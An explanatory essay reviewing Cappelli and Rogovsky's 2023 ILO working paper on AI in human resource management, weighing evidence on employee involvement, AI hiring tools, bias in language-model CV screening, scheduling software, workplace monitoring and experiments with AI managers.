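# Cappelli and Rogovsky on AI in human resource management and the ILO's human-centred agenda

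## What the 2023 paper asks and why the ILO published it

In July 2023 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for the world of work, published *Artificial intelligence in human resource management*, a 17-page working paper by Peter Cappelli and Nikolai Rogovsky. Cappelli is a management professor who directs the Center for Human Resources at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Rogovsky was his co-author on an earlier study of employee involvement. Human resource management (HRM) is the work of recruiting, paying, scheduling, assessing and promoting an organisation's employees. Cappelli and Rogovsky (2023) ask whether using artificial intelligence (AI) in HRM conflicts with the ILO's policy that employees should have more representation and involvement in their firms. They think it may, and they offer guidance on where employers should use AI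 and where it will probably cause more trouble than it is worth.

Everything attributed to the paper here comes from its published abstract. The evidence for and against the paper's claims comes from other work, some of it by Cappelli and Rogovsky.

### The ILO and its human-centred agenda

The Treaty of Versailles created the ILO in 1919. According to the UN office in Geneva, its founders believed that lasting peace required social justice, and that social justice required decent working conditions. The ILO has 187 member states and is the only UN agency in which representatives of employers and workers sit alongside governments. Together the three groups write international labour standards, which are either conventions that bind the countries that ratify them or non-binding recommendations.

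The ILO calls the kind of job it wants "decent work". The definition reprinted in *ILO definition of Decent Work*, from the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), covers fair income, security, equal treatment, and the freedom to voice concerns, organise and take part in decisions that affect one's life. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, lists four pillars of decent work: productive and freely chosen work, rights at work, social protection, and social dialogue, meaning negotiation and consultation among governments, employers and workers. So employee involvement, where workers take part in decisions about their work directly or through representatives, was part of the ILO's idea of a good job well before AI became a concern.

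The phrase "human-centred agenda" comes from *Work for a brighter future* (2019), the report of the Global Commission on the Future of Work, which the ILO had set up. The commission called for more investment in people's capabilities, in the institutions of work, and in decent and sustainable work. On AI, it said that workers and managers should negotiate the design of work, that humans should make the final decisions affecting work ("human-in-command"), and that governments should regulate data use and hold employers accountable for their algorithms.

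Five months later, in June 2019, the International Labour Conference, where the ILO's members meet, adopted a Centenary Declaration. In it the ILO (2019) undertook to put workers' rights, and everyone's needs and aspirations, at the heart of economic, social and environmental policy. The Declaration is vaguer about technology than the panel's report. In it, the members call for policies on privacy, personal data and the digital transformation of work, but do not mention AI. They want to use technical progress and productivity growth to achieve decent work, including through social dialogue. Within firms, they endorse "effective workplace cooperation" as long as it respects collective bargaining and does not undermine trade unions.

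That background largely explains why the ILO would publish a paper on HRM software. The Global Commission had recommended that the ILO become a focal point for examining how technology can improve the design of work and workers' well-being, and the Conference wanted it to continue the research behind its policy advice. But a working paper is not policy, and Cappelli and Rogovsky's guidance binds neither the ILO nor its members. *AI in human resource management* (Berg and Johnston, 2025), a later paper in the same series, carries the ILO's notice that the opinions are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect its own.

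### The argument in the abstract

The abstract is one paragraph long, and its argument has five steps:

1. Inside the firm, the human-centred agenda means broader employee representation and involvement.
2. Representation and involvement could be powerful sources of productivity growth.
3. The use of AI in various areas of HRM may make the agenda harder to carry out.
4. Firms are adopting AI with enthusiasm, while their understanding of its effects on the workforce often lags behind or is not a priority for them.
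5. There is therefore a use for guidance on when and where to encourage AI in HRM, and where it is likely to cause more problems than it solves.

Cappelli and Rogovsky begin with a reading of ILO policy that holds up reasonably well against the texts. The Declaration has a good deal on social dialogue and collective bargaining but rather little on what should happen inside a particular company, so with "broader employee representation and involvement" they are translating a general commitment into something a firm could do. They also describe the agenda in almost the Declaration's own words, but leave out its separate mention of workers' rights.

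That omission may only be for brevity, but everything that follows is affected by whether involvement is justified as a right or as a way to raise output. An employer owes employees a right whether or not it is profitable, but if the case for involvement is higher output, an AI tool that raises output more would be a good reason to give involvement up. The ILO's texts contain both arguments. The productivity argument is the one that might persuade an employer who does not share the ILO's values, which is presumably why it comes so early.

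The argument involves two value judgements that data cannot settle. One is that employees ought to have a say. The other is what counts as a "problem" in the last step, and for whom. For example, a screening tool might let an employer fill vacancies a week faster but give rejected applicants no reasons, and so no chance to object. Researchers can measure the time saved and count the wrong rejections, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

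The remaining questions are empirical: whether involving workers raises productivity, whether firms understand their tools, and whether those tools leave workers with less influence.

### Does employee involvement raise productivity?

A well-run firm might both consult its staff and produce more per hour without one causing the other, so finding the two together proves little. A proper test needs similar workplaces where something other than good management, such as a lottery or a change in the law, determined which workers were consulted.

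Cappelli and Rogovsky had studied employee involvement before. *Employee Involvement and Organizational Citizenship* (1998) used 1992 surveys of employees and their supervisors at eight companies. It measured performance by "organizational citizenship behavior", the useful things people choose to do for an organisation without explicit reward. Involvement in how the work is organised increased this behaviour, partly by changing people's tasks and partly directly. Involvement in decisions about employment practices had no direct effect and only small indirect ones.

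This somewhat complicates the 2023 argument, because hiring, pay and promotion are employment practices and make up much of HRM. If the benefit comes mainly from letting people help organise their own work, software that assigns tasks and shifts threatens more of that benefit than software that sorts job applications. However, the data are more than thirty years old and measure helpfulness rather than output.

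Cappelli and Neumark (2001), in *Do “High-Performance” Work Practices Improve Establishment-Level Outcomes?*, used a stronger design. Their national sample of workplaces included data from before the practices had spread, so they could compare each workplace with its own past. Practices that transferred power to employees raised labour costs per employee, which may mean that employees earned more. The evidence that productivity rose was statistically weak, and output per dollar spent on labour hardly changed. On those numbers, workers may be better off while the employer roughly breaks even. The ILO could reasonably call that a success, but a finance director would want a further reason to adopt the practices.

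The best support for the word "powerful" comes from an experiment in a Chinese clothing factory. In *Having a voice in your group*, Wu and Paluck (2025) randomly assigned 65 sewing groups (1,752 workers) to two kinds of morning meeting. Half kept their usual meetings, in which the supervisor talked and the workers listened, while a researcher observed. In the other half, the workers discussed production for 20 minutes once a week for six weeks while the supervisor kept quiet. These workers' piece-rate earnings were about 10.6% higher than the other groups' during those six weeks, and the gap was about as large for six weeks after the meetings stopped. Working hours did not differ significantly, so the workers were producing more in the same time.

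That is a large effect for two hours of discussion per group. But it comes from one factory, where pay depended entirely on output and the workers had rarely been asked their opinion. The meetings were about how to do the work, which fits the 1998 result.

Other trials have studied worker voice, meaning workers' ability to raise concerns and influence decisions that affect them, without giving workers any part in the decision itself. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham randomly selected workers in Indian garment factories for an anonymous feedback survey just after a disappointing pay rise. Quitting and absence both fell, which saves employers money but is different from raising output per hour.

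Formal representation has had smaller effects. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, review their research on codetermination, the European system in which workers elect representatives to company boards or works councils. They used a German reform as a natural experiment. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep a third of their supervisory board seats for workers, while those founded later, if small enough, did not. They found no detectable effect on wages and could rule out one larger than about 4%. Investment did not fall either, contrary to a well-known prediction that workers on boards would drain the firm's resources. In Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, wages rose slightly and labour productivity rose by more. Finnish firms and workers negotiate the form of representation,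 and they usually choose one closer to information sharing than to shared control.

At the level of whole countries, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer's *What Does Codetermination Do?* found no effect of such reforms on aggregate economic outcomes, although the margins of error are wide. One explanation is that shareholders can outvote worker representatives, who are nearly always a minority on the board. Another is that many European workplaces already consult workers informally, so the law adds little.

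On this evidence, "could be" is fair but "powerful" is optimistic. Worker involvement rarely seems to hurt output and sometimes raises it a good deal, mostly where workers can discuss their immediate work. Giving workers a board seat probably won't raise productivity sharply.

### Are firms adopting AI faster than they understand it?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, the use of software to do, wholly or partly, what human managers did. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures overstate the use of AI because the definition includes ordinary software for allocating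 shifts or recording hours.

It is harder to establish whether understanding lags. The ideal evidence would show how many firms measured the effects on their staff before and after introducing a tool. Berg and Johnston write that there have been few comprehensive assessments of whether AI is useful for managing people. They cite a 2023 survey of large firms by the consultancy ISG, in which a third of organisations were prioritising AI and analytics in their HR technology plans, while fewer than half had realised business value from their investments. If firms are unsure whether the software helps the business, they probably don't know how it affects employees.

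In the OECD survey, 27% of managers using the tools said that they or their colleagues could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern of this kind.

The evidence gives less support to the abstract's other suggestion, that firms do not treat the effects on workers as a priority. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard in place, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. Concern for workers was also among the more common reasons for not adopting the tools in the five countries other than the United States. Guidelines cost very little, and the OECD itself wants more research on whether any of these measures work, but firms that write guidelines have at least noticed the issue.

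### Does AI in HRM reduce employees' say?

The paper's title depends on this link, which has the least direct evidence. A good test would measure how much influence workers had over a decision before and after the software arrived, both in firms that adopted it and in similar firms that did not. Neither the adoption surveys nor the trials of worker involvement do this.

Managers could plausibly consult employees without the consultation having any effect. Most HR software comes from outside vendors, typically as an add-on to services the firm already buys, and Berg and Johnston note that HR staff often lack the training to interpret quantitative results. A manager in that position can ask employees what they think of the shift system or the scoring of their work, but may be unable to change it or even explain it.

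However, managers at almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey say they consult workers or their representatives about these tools, so adoption does not automatically exclude workers. The figure does not show whether firms consulted them before or after buying the tools. Workers' influence also depends on national law. Jäger and Schoefer describe how German works councils, which cover about 40% of the country's workers, have co-decision rights over working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures, so an employer with a council cannot settle those matters alone, whatever software it has bought. Whether a product reduces workers' say or gives them something new to bargain over may well depend on the country.

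### Reception

The paper has drawn little attention from other researchers. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists only one work that cites Cappelli and Rogovsky, a 2024 Bulgarian paper on organisational leadership, though the index misses some citations. *A Brave New World of Human Resources Research* (Nyberg, Schleicher and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *Journal of Management* that Cappelli co-wrote, cites the paper once, in a sentence about bias, ethics, the nature of work and the changing role of humans in organisations.

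Two years later, Berg and Johnston cover many of the same topics for the ILO and conclude that optimism about AI in HRM is misplaced. They thank Rogovsky for his comments but do not cite the 2023 paper, though they do cite a 2019 article that Cappelli wrote with Prasanna Tambe and Valery Yakubovich.

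## Deciding whether to use AI in hiring

Cappelli and Rogovsky want guidance on where employers should use AI. Hiring is a natural place to start because, according to Berg and Johnston, AI has changed it more than any other part of HRM. Applicants are not yet employees and have nobody to represent them inside the firm, so employee involvement matters less in hiring than it will once they start work. The employer needs to find out whether a tool picks the right people, and to be able to defend the result to those who don't get the job.

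Four years before the ILO paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources Management* (Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich, 2019) described a substantial gap between the promise of AI in HR and the reality. It identified four difficulties: HR outcomes are complex, the data sets are small, employers must answer for the fairness and legality of their decisions, and employees may react badly to being managed by algorithm. Berg and Johnston offer a shorter test, which covers the system's objective, the data it relies on, and how it is programmed. An employer can apply both in the order the decisions come up.

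### Defining a good employee

Software that learns from past hires needs someone to label which of them were good. Tambe told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business magazine, that organisations find it hard to define a good hire, especially because so many people work in teams.

An employer who can't define the outcome will tend to measure something related instead. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada, a federal body, piloted AI in hiring, hoping to reduce bias, save time and match candidates better to jobs. Berg and Johnston reconstruct the system from the patent documents of the start-up that made it. It was meant to find people with a "growth mindset", roughly the belief that people can develop their abilities. Software transcribed each candidate's recorded interview and searched the transcript for words on a fixed list, such as "growth", "development" and "learning". The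 more often a candidate used these words, the higher the score, and the Board used the scores to inform its hiring decisions.

The problem here is the objective rather than opacity, since the programming is simple enough for anyone to follow. A candidate can talk about learning without having a growth mindset, and having one doesn't guarantee that they will be good at the job. Candidates who have guessed the word list can also raise their scores at will. Berg and Johnston concede that human interviewers also assume that a good answer means a good employee. They don't report how the successful candidates performed in the job, so they identify a weak design but don't show that it led to poor hires. But they conclude that poorly defined objectives are a bigger problem for recruitment tools than biased data, which gets most of the attention.

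### Finding suitable data

Even with a good definition, most employers have few examples to learn from. An advertiser can collect millions of clicks, while an HR department, as Tambe told Knowledge at Wharton, may have one data point per employee on something like pay or quitting. In the same interview, Cappelli also described firms that keep performance data and applicants' details in separate systems, and tend to throw away the applicants' details after hiring someone. Sometimes whoever runs one system refuses to share its data.

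Optimisation, which means choosing whatever scores best on a stated, measurable goal, creates another problem that more records of the same kind would not solve. Cappelli's example is a firm where the people who did well in the past were white men. An algorithm fitted to that history will recommend hiring more white men. The firm has no data on how well the people it never hired would have done. Deleting gender from the data only partly helps, because other details, such as college courses, can stand in for it.

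The likely result is adverse impact, in which members of a protected group pass a selection practice at a markedly lower rate than others, whether or not anyone intends it. This can happen without a history of prejudice. Berg and Johnston describe an experiment in which researchers placed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology on Facebook, and fewer women than men saw it. The researchers concluded that this happened because the platform's software was optimized for views per dollar and advertisers pay more to reach women.

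Data can also be plentiful and balanced but irrelevant. One assessment measured applicants' appetite for risk and reaction time by having them inflate a digital balloon for a reward. Berg and Johnston point out that an employer could collect scores from a perfectly representative sample and still not know whether the scores predict anything about the job.

### Building or buying

Building a tool in-house gives the employer control over the objective and the data, but it is slow. Berg and Johnston describe a large multinational that spent two years building one. In the first pilot, the candidates the system identified as promising were often not the ones managers rated highly. The developers asked hiring managers to write down why they chose or rejected people, and retrained the system on those answers. The system still had shortcomings, and the company settled on a hybrid of machine learning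 and human expertise. The hybrid used simple linear methods rather than neural networks so that staff could explain its results.

Berg and Johnston present this as a good example because HR staff took part throughout and came to trust the outcome. It is a good example of involving staff, but weaker evidence of better hiring. Retraining on managers' reasons brings the system closer to the managers' judgment, which may have been wrong in the first place, and Berg and Johnston give no figures on how the new hires performed.

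Most employers can't spend two years on this and will buy something. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, without adapting them. A bought product comes with somebody else's data and idea of success, so Cappelli advises employers to test it on their own data before investing. He adds that employers in the United States would need that evidence anyway to defend against a claim of adverse impact. Employers should also check how the software applies its criteria. Berg and Johnston cite a case in which software rejected a qualified engineer because his engineering degree was a Bachelor of Arts rather than a Bachelor of Science.

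### Testing the tool

Testing a tool on the firm's own data is sound advice, but many employers will find it hard to follow. In an invented example, an employer records a tool's scores without acting on them, then looks at how 200 hires turned out. Of the 100 who scored above the tool's cut-off, 60 did well, compared with 50 of the 100 who scored below it.

The tool seems to improve the result by 10 percentage points. But the standard error of that gap is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07, or 7 points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about −4 to +24 points. The tool might help a lot or do slight harm, and 200 hires are too few to tell which. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap, the employer would need about 385 hires in each group, and few firms hire 770 people into comparable jobs.

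The test also requires the employer to hire people the tool would have screened out. A firm that enforces the cut-off from the first day never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. So most employers will have to rely heavily on other people's experiments.

### AI interviews compared with human ones

Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that current practice in much of HR is "so lousy" that doing better might not be all that hard. Recent field experiments with real applicants suggest he was right, at least about interviews.

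Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, with a company recruiting for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group.

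Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were also 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to be in it a month later, which suggests that the increase in offers wasn't simply due to recruiters becoming more lenient. Staying for a month is a weak measure of a good employee, but it is the one the company uses. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. They think the AI did better because its interviews were more consistent and so drew out more relevant information.

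When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. However, 5% ended an AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected another 7%. The savings are less clear, since eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the experiment ended.

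AI interviews may also help recruiters choose whom to shortlist. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 1,108 applicants for technical jobs, all of whom had completed an AI interview, between two sets of recruiters. One set saw each applicant's CV and an automated score for it, and the other also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates shortlisted using the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The standard error is 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. A second experiment began with 34,493 applicants and found a 20-point gain, but so few people reached the final interview that the 95% interval includes zero.

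Part of the benefit seems to come from catching exaggerated CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who finished the AI interview had listed a required skill on their CV in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill classifications. Two of the researchers work for the platform that makes the AI interviewer, and the team did not follow the hires into their jobs.

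About three-quarters of the applicants whom Aka and colleagues invited to the AI interview never completed it. How much this matters depends on who drops out. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different kinds of interview, or to none. One-way interviews, where applicants record their answers without a live interviewer, cut the share who continued by about 53%, while live online interviews cut it by 20%. The one-way format put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it.

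Among the applicants who stayed, however, a commercial AI tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as professional recruiters' scores at predicting employment and seniority a year later. These outcomes reflect success anywhere in the labour market rather than performance in a particular job, but they are a much better measure than agreement with a manager. The share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI scores than on the recruiters' shortlists. Employers who use one-way interviews may therefore lose some women who would have been shortlisted on their AI scores.

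### Bias and accuracy in reading CVs

Early language models reproduced the discrimination that Cappelli worried about. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans, and asked whether to call each one back. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back the White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in an earlier experiment at 108 large US companies.

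None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White names. Four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. As Gao and colleagues say, favouring groups that employers have long excluded is still unequal treatment. Only GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap on either race or gender, so equal treatment is possible but an employer cannot assume it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found little or no name bias in four models, even with Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

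The wording of a job advertisement, as well as a candidate's name, can trigger bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording in tests of six models that anyone can download. "Agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary wording lowered non-White candidates' scores by considerably more. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's group. Many real CVs have no such label, so the effect may be smaller in practice, but a test that varies only the names would miss it.

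*Monocultural Biases* (2026) made 121,600 queries to each model it examined and reports that different models have correlated biases. If many employers use these models, the same people may be turned away everywhere, a risk that no single employer can detect.

A model can treat groups fairly and still fail to recognise the better candidate. Castleman and colleagues tested this with pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one to three more that were relevant to the job. With three extra qualifications, the best models picked the stronger candidate 98–99% of the time. With one, GPT-5 did so 83–90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 87–93%. Most errors were refusals to choose rather than wrong choices, which matters less if a person then looks at the pair. Accuracy was about nine points lower on average with real CVs. Larger and newer models did better, so current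 ones would probably score higher. However, the test measures how well a model reads a CV against a job description, not whether the description lists the right things.

### Explaining the result

Explainability is the ability to say why a system gave a particular result. Cappelli contrasts two ways of hiring. A generation ago, a careful employer might have given each candidate an intelligence test, a personality test, a structured interview and perhaps a work sample. The hiring manager would see, say, five separate scores and could explain that the successful candidate had done well on three of them. A machine-learning system combines those scores and any other available data, even commuting distance, into one score. Cappelli accepts that this score may well predict better. But the employer may be unable to explain how the system reached it, and so may not notice that it is penalising women.

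Language models will give plain-English reasons for any decision, but those reasons are unreliable. Roy and colleagues found that the models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they offered. When Castleman and colleagues presented equally qualified candidates, some models chose one anyway and cited "better formatting", though the formatting was much the same. Roy and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two CVs significantly changed which one a model selected.

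It is sensible to have the model assess each requirement separately and cite the evidence in the CV. This restores something like Cappelli's five scores, which a recruiter can check one by one. It won't show how the model works internally, but a rejected applicant mostly needs to know which requirement they failed and whether that was a mistake.

### What language models change

Small data sets are the difficulty from the 2019 article that has eased the most. An employer no longer needs thousands of past hires to train a system that can read a CV or hold an interview, though it still needs them to check that the system works. The concern about repeating past exclusion is also weaker, because a general-purpose model is not trained on one firm's past hiring decisions. But the direction of bias has changed between model releases, so an employer should test for bias again whenever the vendor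 changes the model.

Language models have done much less to address complexity and accountability. They can identify a "growth mindset" far more intelligently than a word count can, but a growth mindset may still be the wrong thing to look for. Accountability may even have become harder, because a busy recruiter is more likely to be satisfied by a fluent but false reason than by a bare number.

All this favours using AI to collect information consistently and leaving the decision to a person, the arrangement tested by Jabarian and Henkel and by Aka and colleagues. The case for automatic rejection is much weaker. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 works on AI recruitment and found none establishing that software could safely make the final decision. Employers may be tempted anyway, because much of the time saving comes from automatic rejection, and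 Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, found that German companies adopt AI in HR mainly for efficiency. A firm filling one senior post should probably read the applications itself because, unlike a call centre that hires hundreds of people a year, it cannot find out whether the tool is making mistakes.

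## Deciding whether to use AI in scheduling, monitoring and performance management

An employer makes a hiring decision once, but scheduling and assessment software may affect an employee every week for years. The software also takes over decisions about how work is organised, the area where Cappelli and Rogovsky's 1998 study found that employee involvement helped most.

Many employers already use software to instruct, monitor and evaluate workers. The OECD asked managers about 15 such tools, and more than three-quarters of the American managers said their firm had at least ten. In the four European countries surveyed, an average of 69% of firms had tools to instruct workers and 67% had tools to monitor them, but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. In Japan the figures were 25%, 32% and 11%. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to punish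 poor performance. Outside the United States, then, employers have been more cautious about using software where a mistake could reduce a worker's pay or lead to dismissal.

### Complaining about a rota

Cappelli explained to Knowledge at Wharton how such software can weaken worker voice. In his example, a supervisor used to decide who in her group worked on Saturdays. Her firm hands the decision to an algorithm, which gives one employee two Saturdays in a row. Complaining to the supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor didn't make the rota and can't explain it. At best, she could give the employee the name of a programmer in Silicon Valley. She also can't admit that the result was unfair and promise to make up for it next week, because she doesn't control that rota either.

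Difficulties arise when the firm sets the rules centrally. The supervisor is still responsible for the group, but she can no longer grant the small favours and adjustments that helped her run it. Her staff have less reason to bring problems to her, and the people who control the software may know nothing about the group. Employees can still complain, but nobody who hears them can do anything, so worker voice has declined even if the rota is no worse. Cappelli thinks that the relationship between supervisors and their staff largely determines how employees feel about their employer, and that firms have not thought through the effects of weakening it.

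However, a firm can buy the software and still let the supervisor change the rota, which would remove most of the problem. Some supervisors also give the worst shifts to people they dislike, and an algorithm could stop that. The managers in the OECD survey don't report losing power, and 60% said the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. But these were mid-level managers judging their own work, and some of the control they gained may have come from the supervisors below them.

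Cappelli made a broader argument in "Stop Overengineering People Management", a 2020 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. According to *The Problems with Optimizing People Management*, an HR Happy Hour podcast episode on which he discussed the article, he argues that optimisation and AI make employees feel less accountable for their work and less interested in contributing beyond their job. This is plausible, since someone who had no part in planning a shift has less reason to feel responsible when it goes badly. The 1998 study measured something close to contributing beyond the job, but its finding that involvement makes people more helpful doesn't show that algorithms make them less so.

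### What a fair rota costs

Scheduling is perhaps the oldest use of algorithms in HRM. Berg and Johnston trace it to the 1950s and Critical Path Analysis, which planners used to finish large projects on time at the lowest cost. The task is still to make the best use of resources within a set of constraints. A factor affects the schedule only if it is included in the goal or the constraints.

In an invented example, a shop needs one person every Saturday. Ann costs 100 per shift and Ben costs 104. Over four weeks, always choosing Ann costs 400, while alternating between them costs 408, or 2% more. Many managers would happily pay that to avoid annoying Ann, but a program set only to minimise cost will choose her every week. The shop gets the fairer rota only if someone adds a constraint, such as "nobody works two Saturdays running".

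Choosing the right constraint is harder than adding one. A limit of three Saturdays in every four would cost only 404, but Ann might still work three in a row. Neither rule helps if Ben doesn't mind Saturdays and Ann hates them, or if Ann needs one particular Saturday off for a wedding. A supervisor learns these things by talking to people, so it makes sense to ask the staff which constraints they want and to let the supervisor change the schedule when something unexpected comes up. The British telecoms company BT goes further and lets its technicians choose from a list of jobs that the software recommends.

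Good results for the employer don't show that workers have benefited. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Massachusetts built an algorithm to match nursing staff with understaffed care homes. The algorithm raised the ratio of staff to residents and the total hours worked per day. The people involved attributed this to close collaboration between the homes, policymakers and the system's designers. Berg and Johnston observe that this account doesn't mention the nurses.

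### Measurable output and digital traces

Warehouse picking does well on Berg and Johnston's three-part test of objective, data and programming. The software directs a picker to a shelf, the picker scans the item, and the scan shows how long the job took. The employer can use these records to work out average speeds and set targets, and may warn or discipline pickers who fall below the minimum. The records measure the job closely, but accurate measurement also makes it easier to push people too hard. Berg and Johnston report that workers in such jobs often face high and ever-increasing targets. An employer can reasonably automate the measurement, but should negotiate the targets with the pickers.

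Even in physical work, someone has to decide what counts as productive. In one project aimed at reducing downtime, researchers tracked slaughterhouse workers with wearable sensors and classified their movements as productive or unproductive. The system did not account for unexpected problems on the line, so it would presumably have classified someone waiting for a colleague to clear a blockage as unproductive. Faster lines are also associated with more injuries, which output measures do not include.

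In call centres and offices, employers often have to infer performance from digital traces. Some call-centre software analyses a worker's voice during a call and recommends what to say and what emotional tone to adopt. Other systems use past calls and inferred personality traits to match workers with customers, though Berg and Johnston say science does not support these inferences. Microsoft Teams records when people are active and how many meetings they attend. But someone away from the keyboard may be working, and two colleagues who exchange many messages may be collaborating or arguing.

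A better model could probably distinguish a quarrel from a collaboration by reading the messages, although employees might reasonably object to that. But it couldn't assess an unrecorded conversation in the corridor. An employer who rewards recorded activity will also encourage people to produce more of it, for example by attending meetings they don't need.

Workers can't easily improve a score if they don't know how the software calculates it. Berg and Johnston describe Rahman's 2021 study of freelancers on a well-known online platform. Clients' ratings had become inflated, so the platform introduced a new scoring algorithm without notice. It kept the formula secret so that freelancers couldn't game it, as people do when a formula is published. But the secrecy also meant that freelancers couldn't tell what they were doing well or badly, or how to raise their scores.

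Employees can ask a manager to explain an algorithm's decision, but the manager may not know how it was made. Cappelli gives the example of someone who misses a promotion because the algorithm scored them 86 and somebody else 92. He told Knowledge at Wharton that employers need to know how the algorithm produced such scores before they discuss them with staff. He suggests first using AI for something less consequential, such as recommending which training course to take next. Employees can ignore a poor recommendation.

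### Monitoring and stress

The ILO has also studied the health risks of this software. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026) examines psychosocial risks, meaning anything in the design or management of work that makes work-related stress more likely. Having little control over one's job was a recognised risk long before AI. Karimova argues that AI may increase this risk, and that intrusive monitoring and excessive data collection may need their own risk categories.

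In a survey of 1,273 American workers, 46% of those who said their employer monitored their productivity electronically "all the time" agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15% of those who said their employer never did so. Of the constantly monitored workers, 53% said they felt anxious at work at least some of the time.

The gap of 31 percentage points is large, but monitoring may not have caused all of it. Employers probably monitor warehouses and call centres more than other workplaces, and the work there might be fast and stressful even without any software. To separate the effect of monitoring from that of the job, researchers would need to compare similar jobs with and without monitoring, or follow the same workers as it was introduced. Karimova also cites a German survey of 8,000 employees, which found that working conditions tended to be worse where technology made more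 of the decisions, but this finding has the same weakness. Karimova deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI at work, so the paper identifies harms that employers should check for but can't show whether a given tool does more harm than good.

### Experiments with AI managers

Experiments can separate the effect of an AI manager from the effect of a stressful job, because the researchers decide who gets which manager. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments. In the first, 229 full-time American workers rated how much status their job gave them, then imagined that an AI algorithm had replaced their boss and rated it again. The average fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. In another, 203 people imagined that their boss was leaving and were told to expect either an algorithm or a new person. The algorithm group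 thought others would see their job as less complex than the other group did (3.84 against 4.37). The gap in status was smaller (3.92 against 4.21) and just missed statistical significance.

These results depend on people's ability to predict their feelings. In a further study, participants expected less status in a remote job under an algorithm, yet 51% chose to see advertisements for algorithm-managed jobs rather than human-managed ones. They may have been curious. Jago and colleagues partly addressed the reliance on predicted feelings in their last study, where GPT-3, an early language model, actually managed people doing a brainstorming task. It gave them instructions, feedback and financial incentives, and they still inferred lower status.

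Lower status need not change how people work. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compared AI with human management. They found no significant difference in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or commitment. Their separate survey of 488 people in the UK showed strong disapproval of replacing human managers with AI, according to a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), *AI and jobs*. People may dislike the idea of an AI manager more than the experience. But Mechanical Turk workers are used to short jobs for strangers, so they had little relationship with a human manager that AI could replace.

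*Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) describes a field experiment inside a company. AI-generated performance feedback created value for the business, but telling employees that it came from AI offset that value. The effect of disclosure was weaker among employees who had been at the company longer. This gives employers an incentive to keep quiet about the AI, but employees who don't know that software is assessing them can't object to it. The paper instead recommends explaining the AI's purpose and limits, and having human managers give feedback to newer staff.

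The most worrying result, which concerns pay, comes from *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. Their 382 workers, who already played the game but varied in skill, had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

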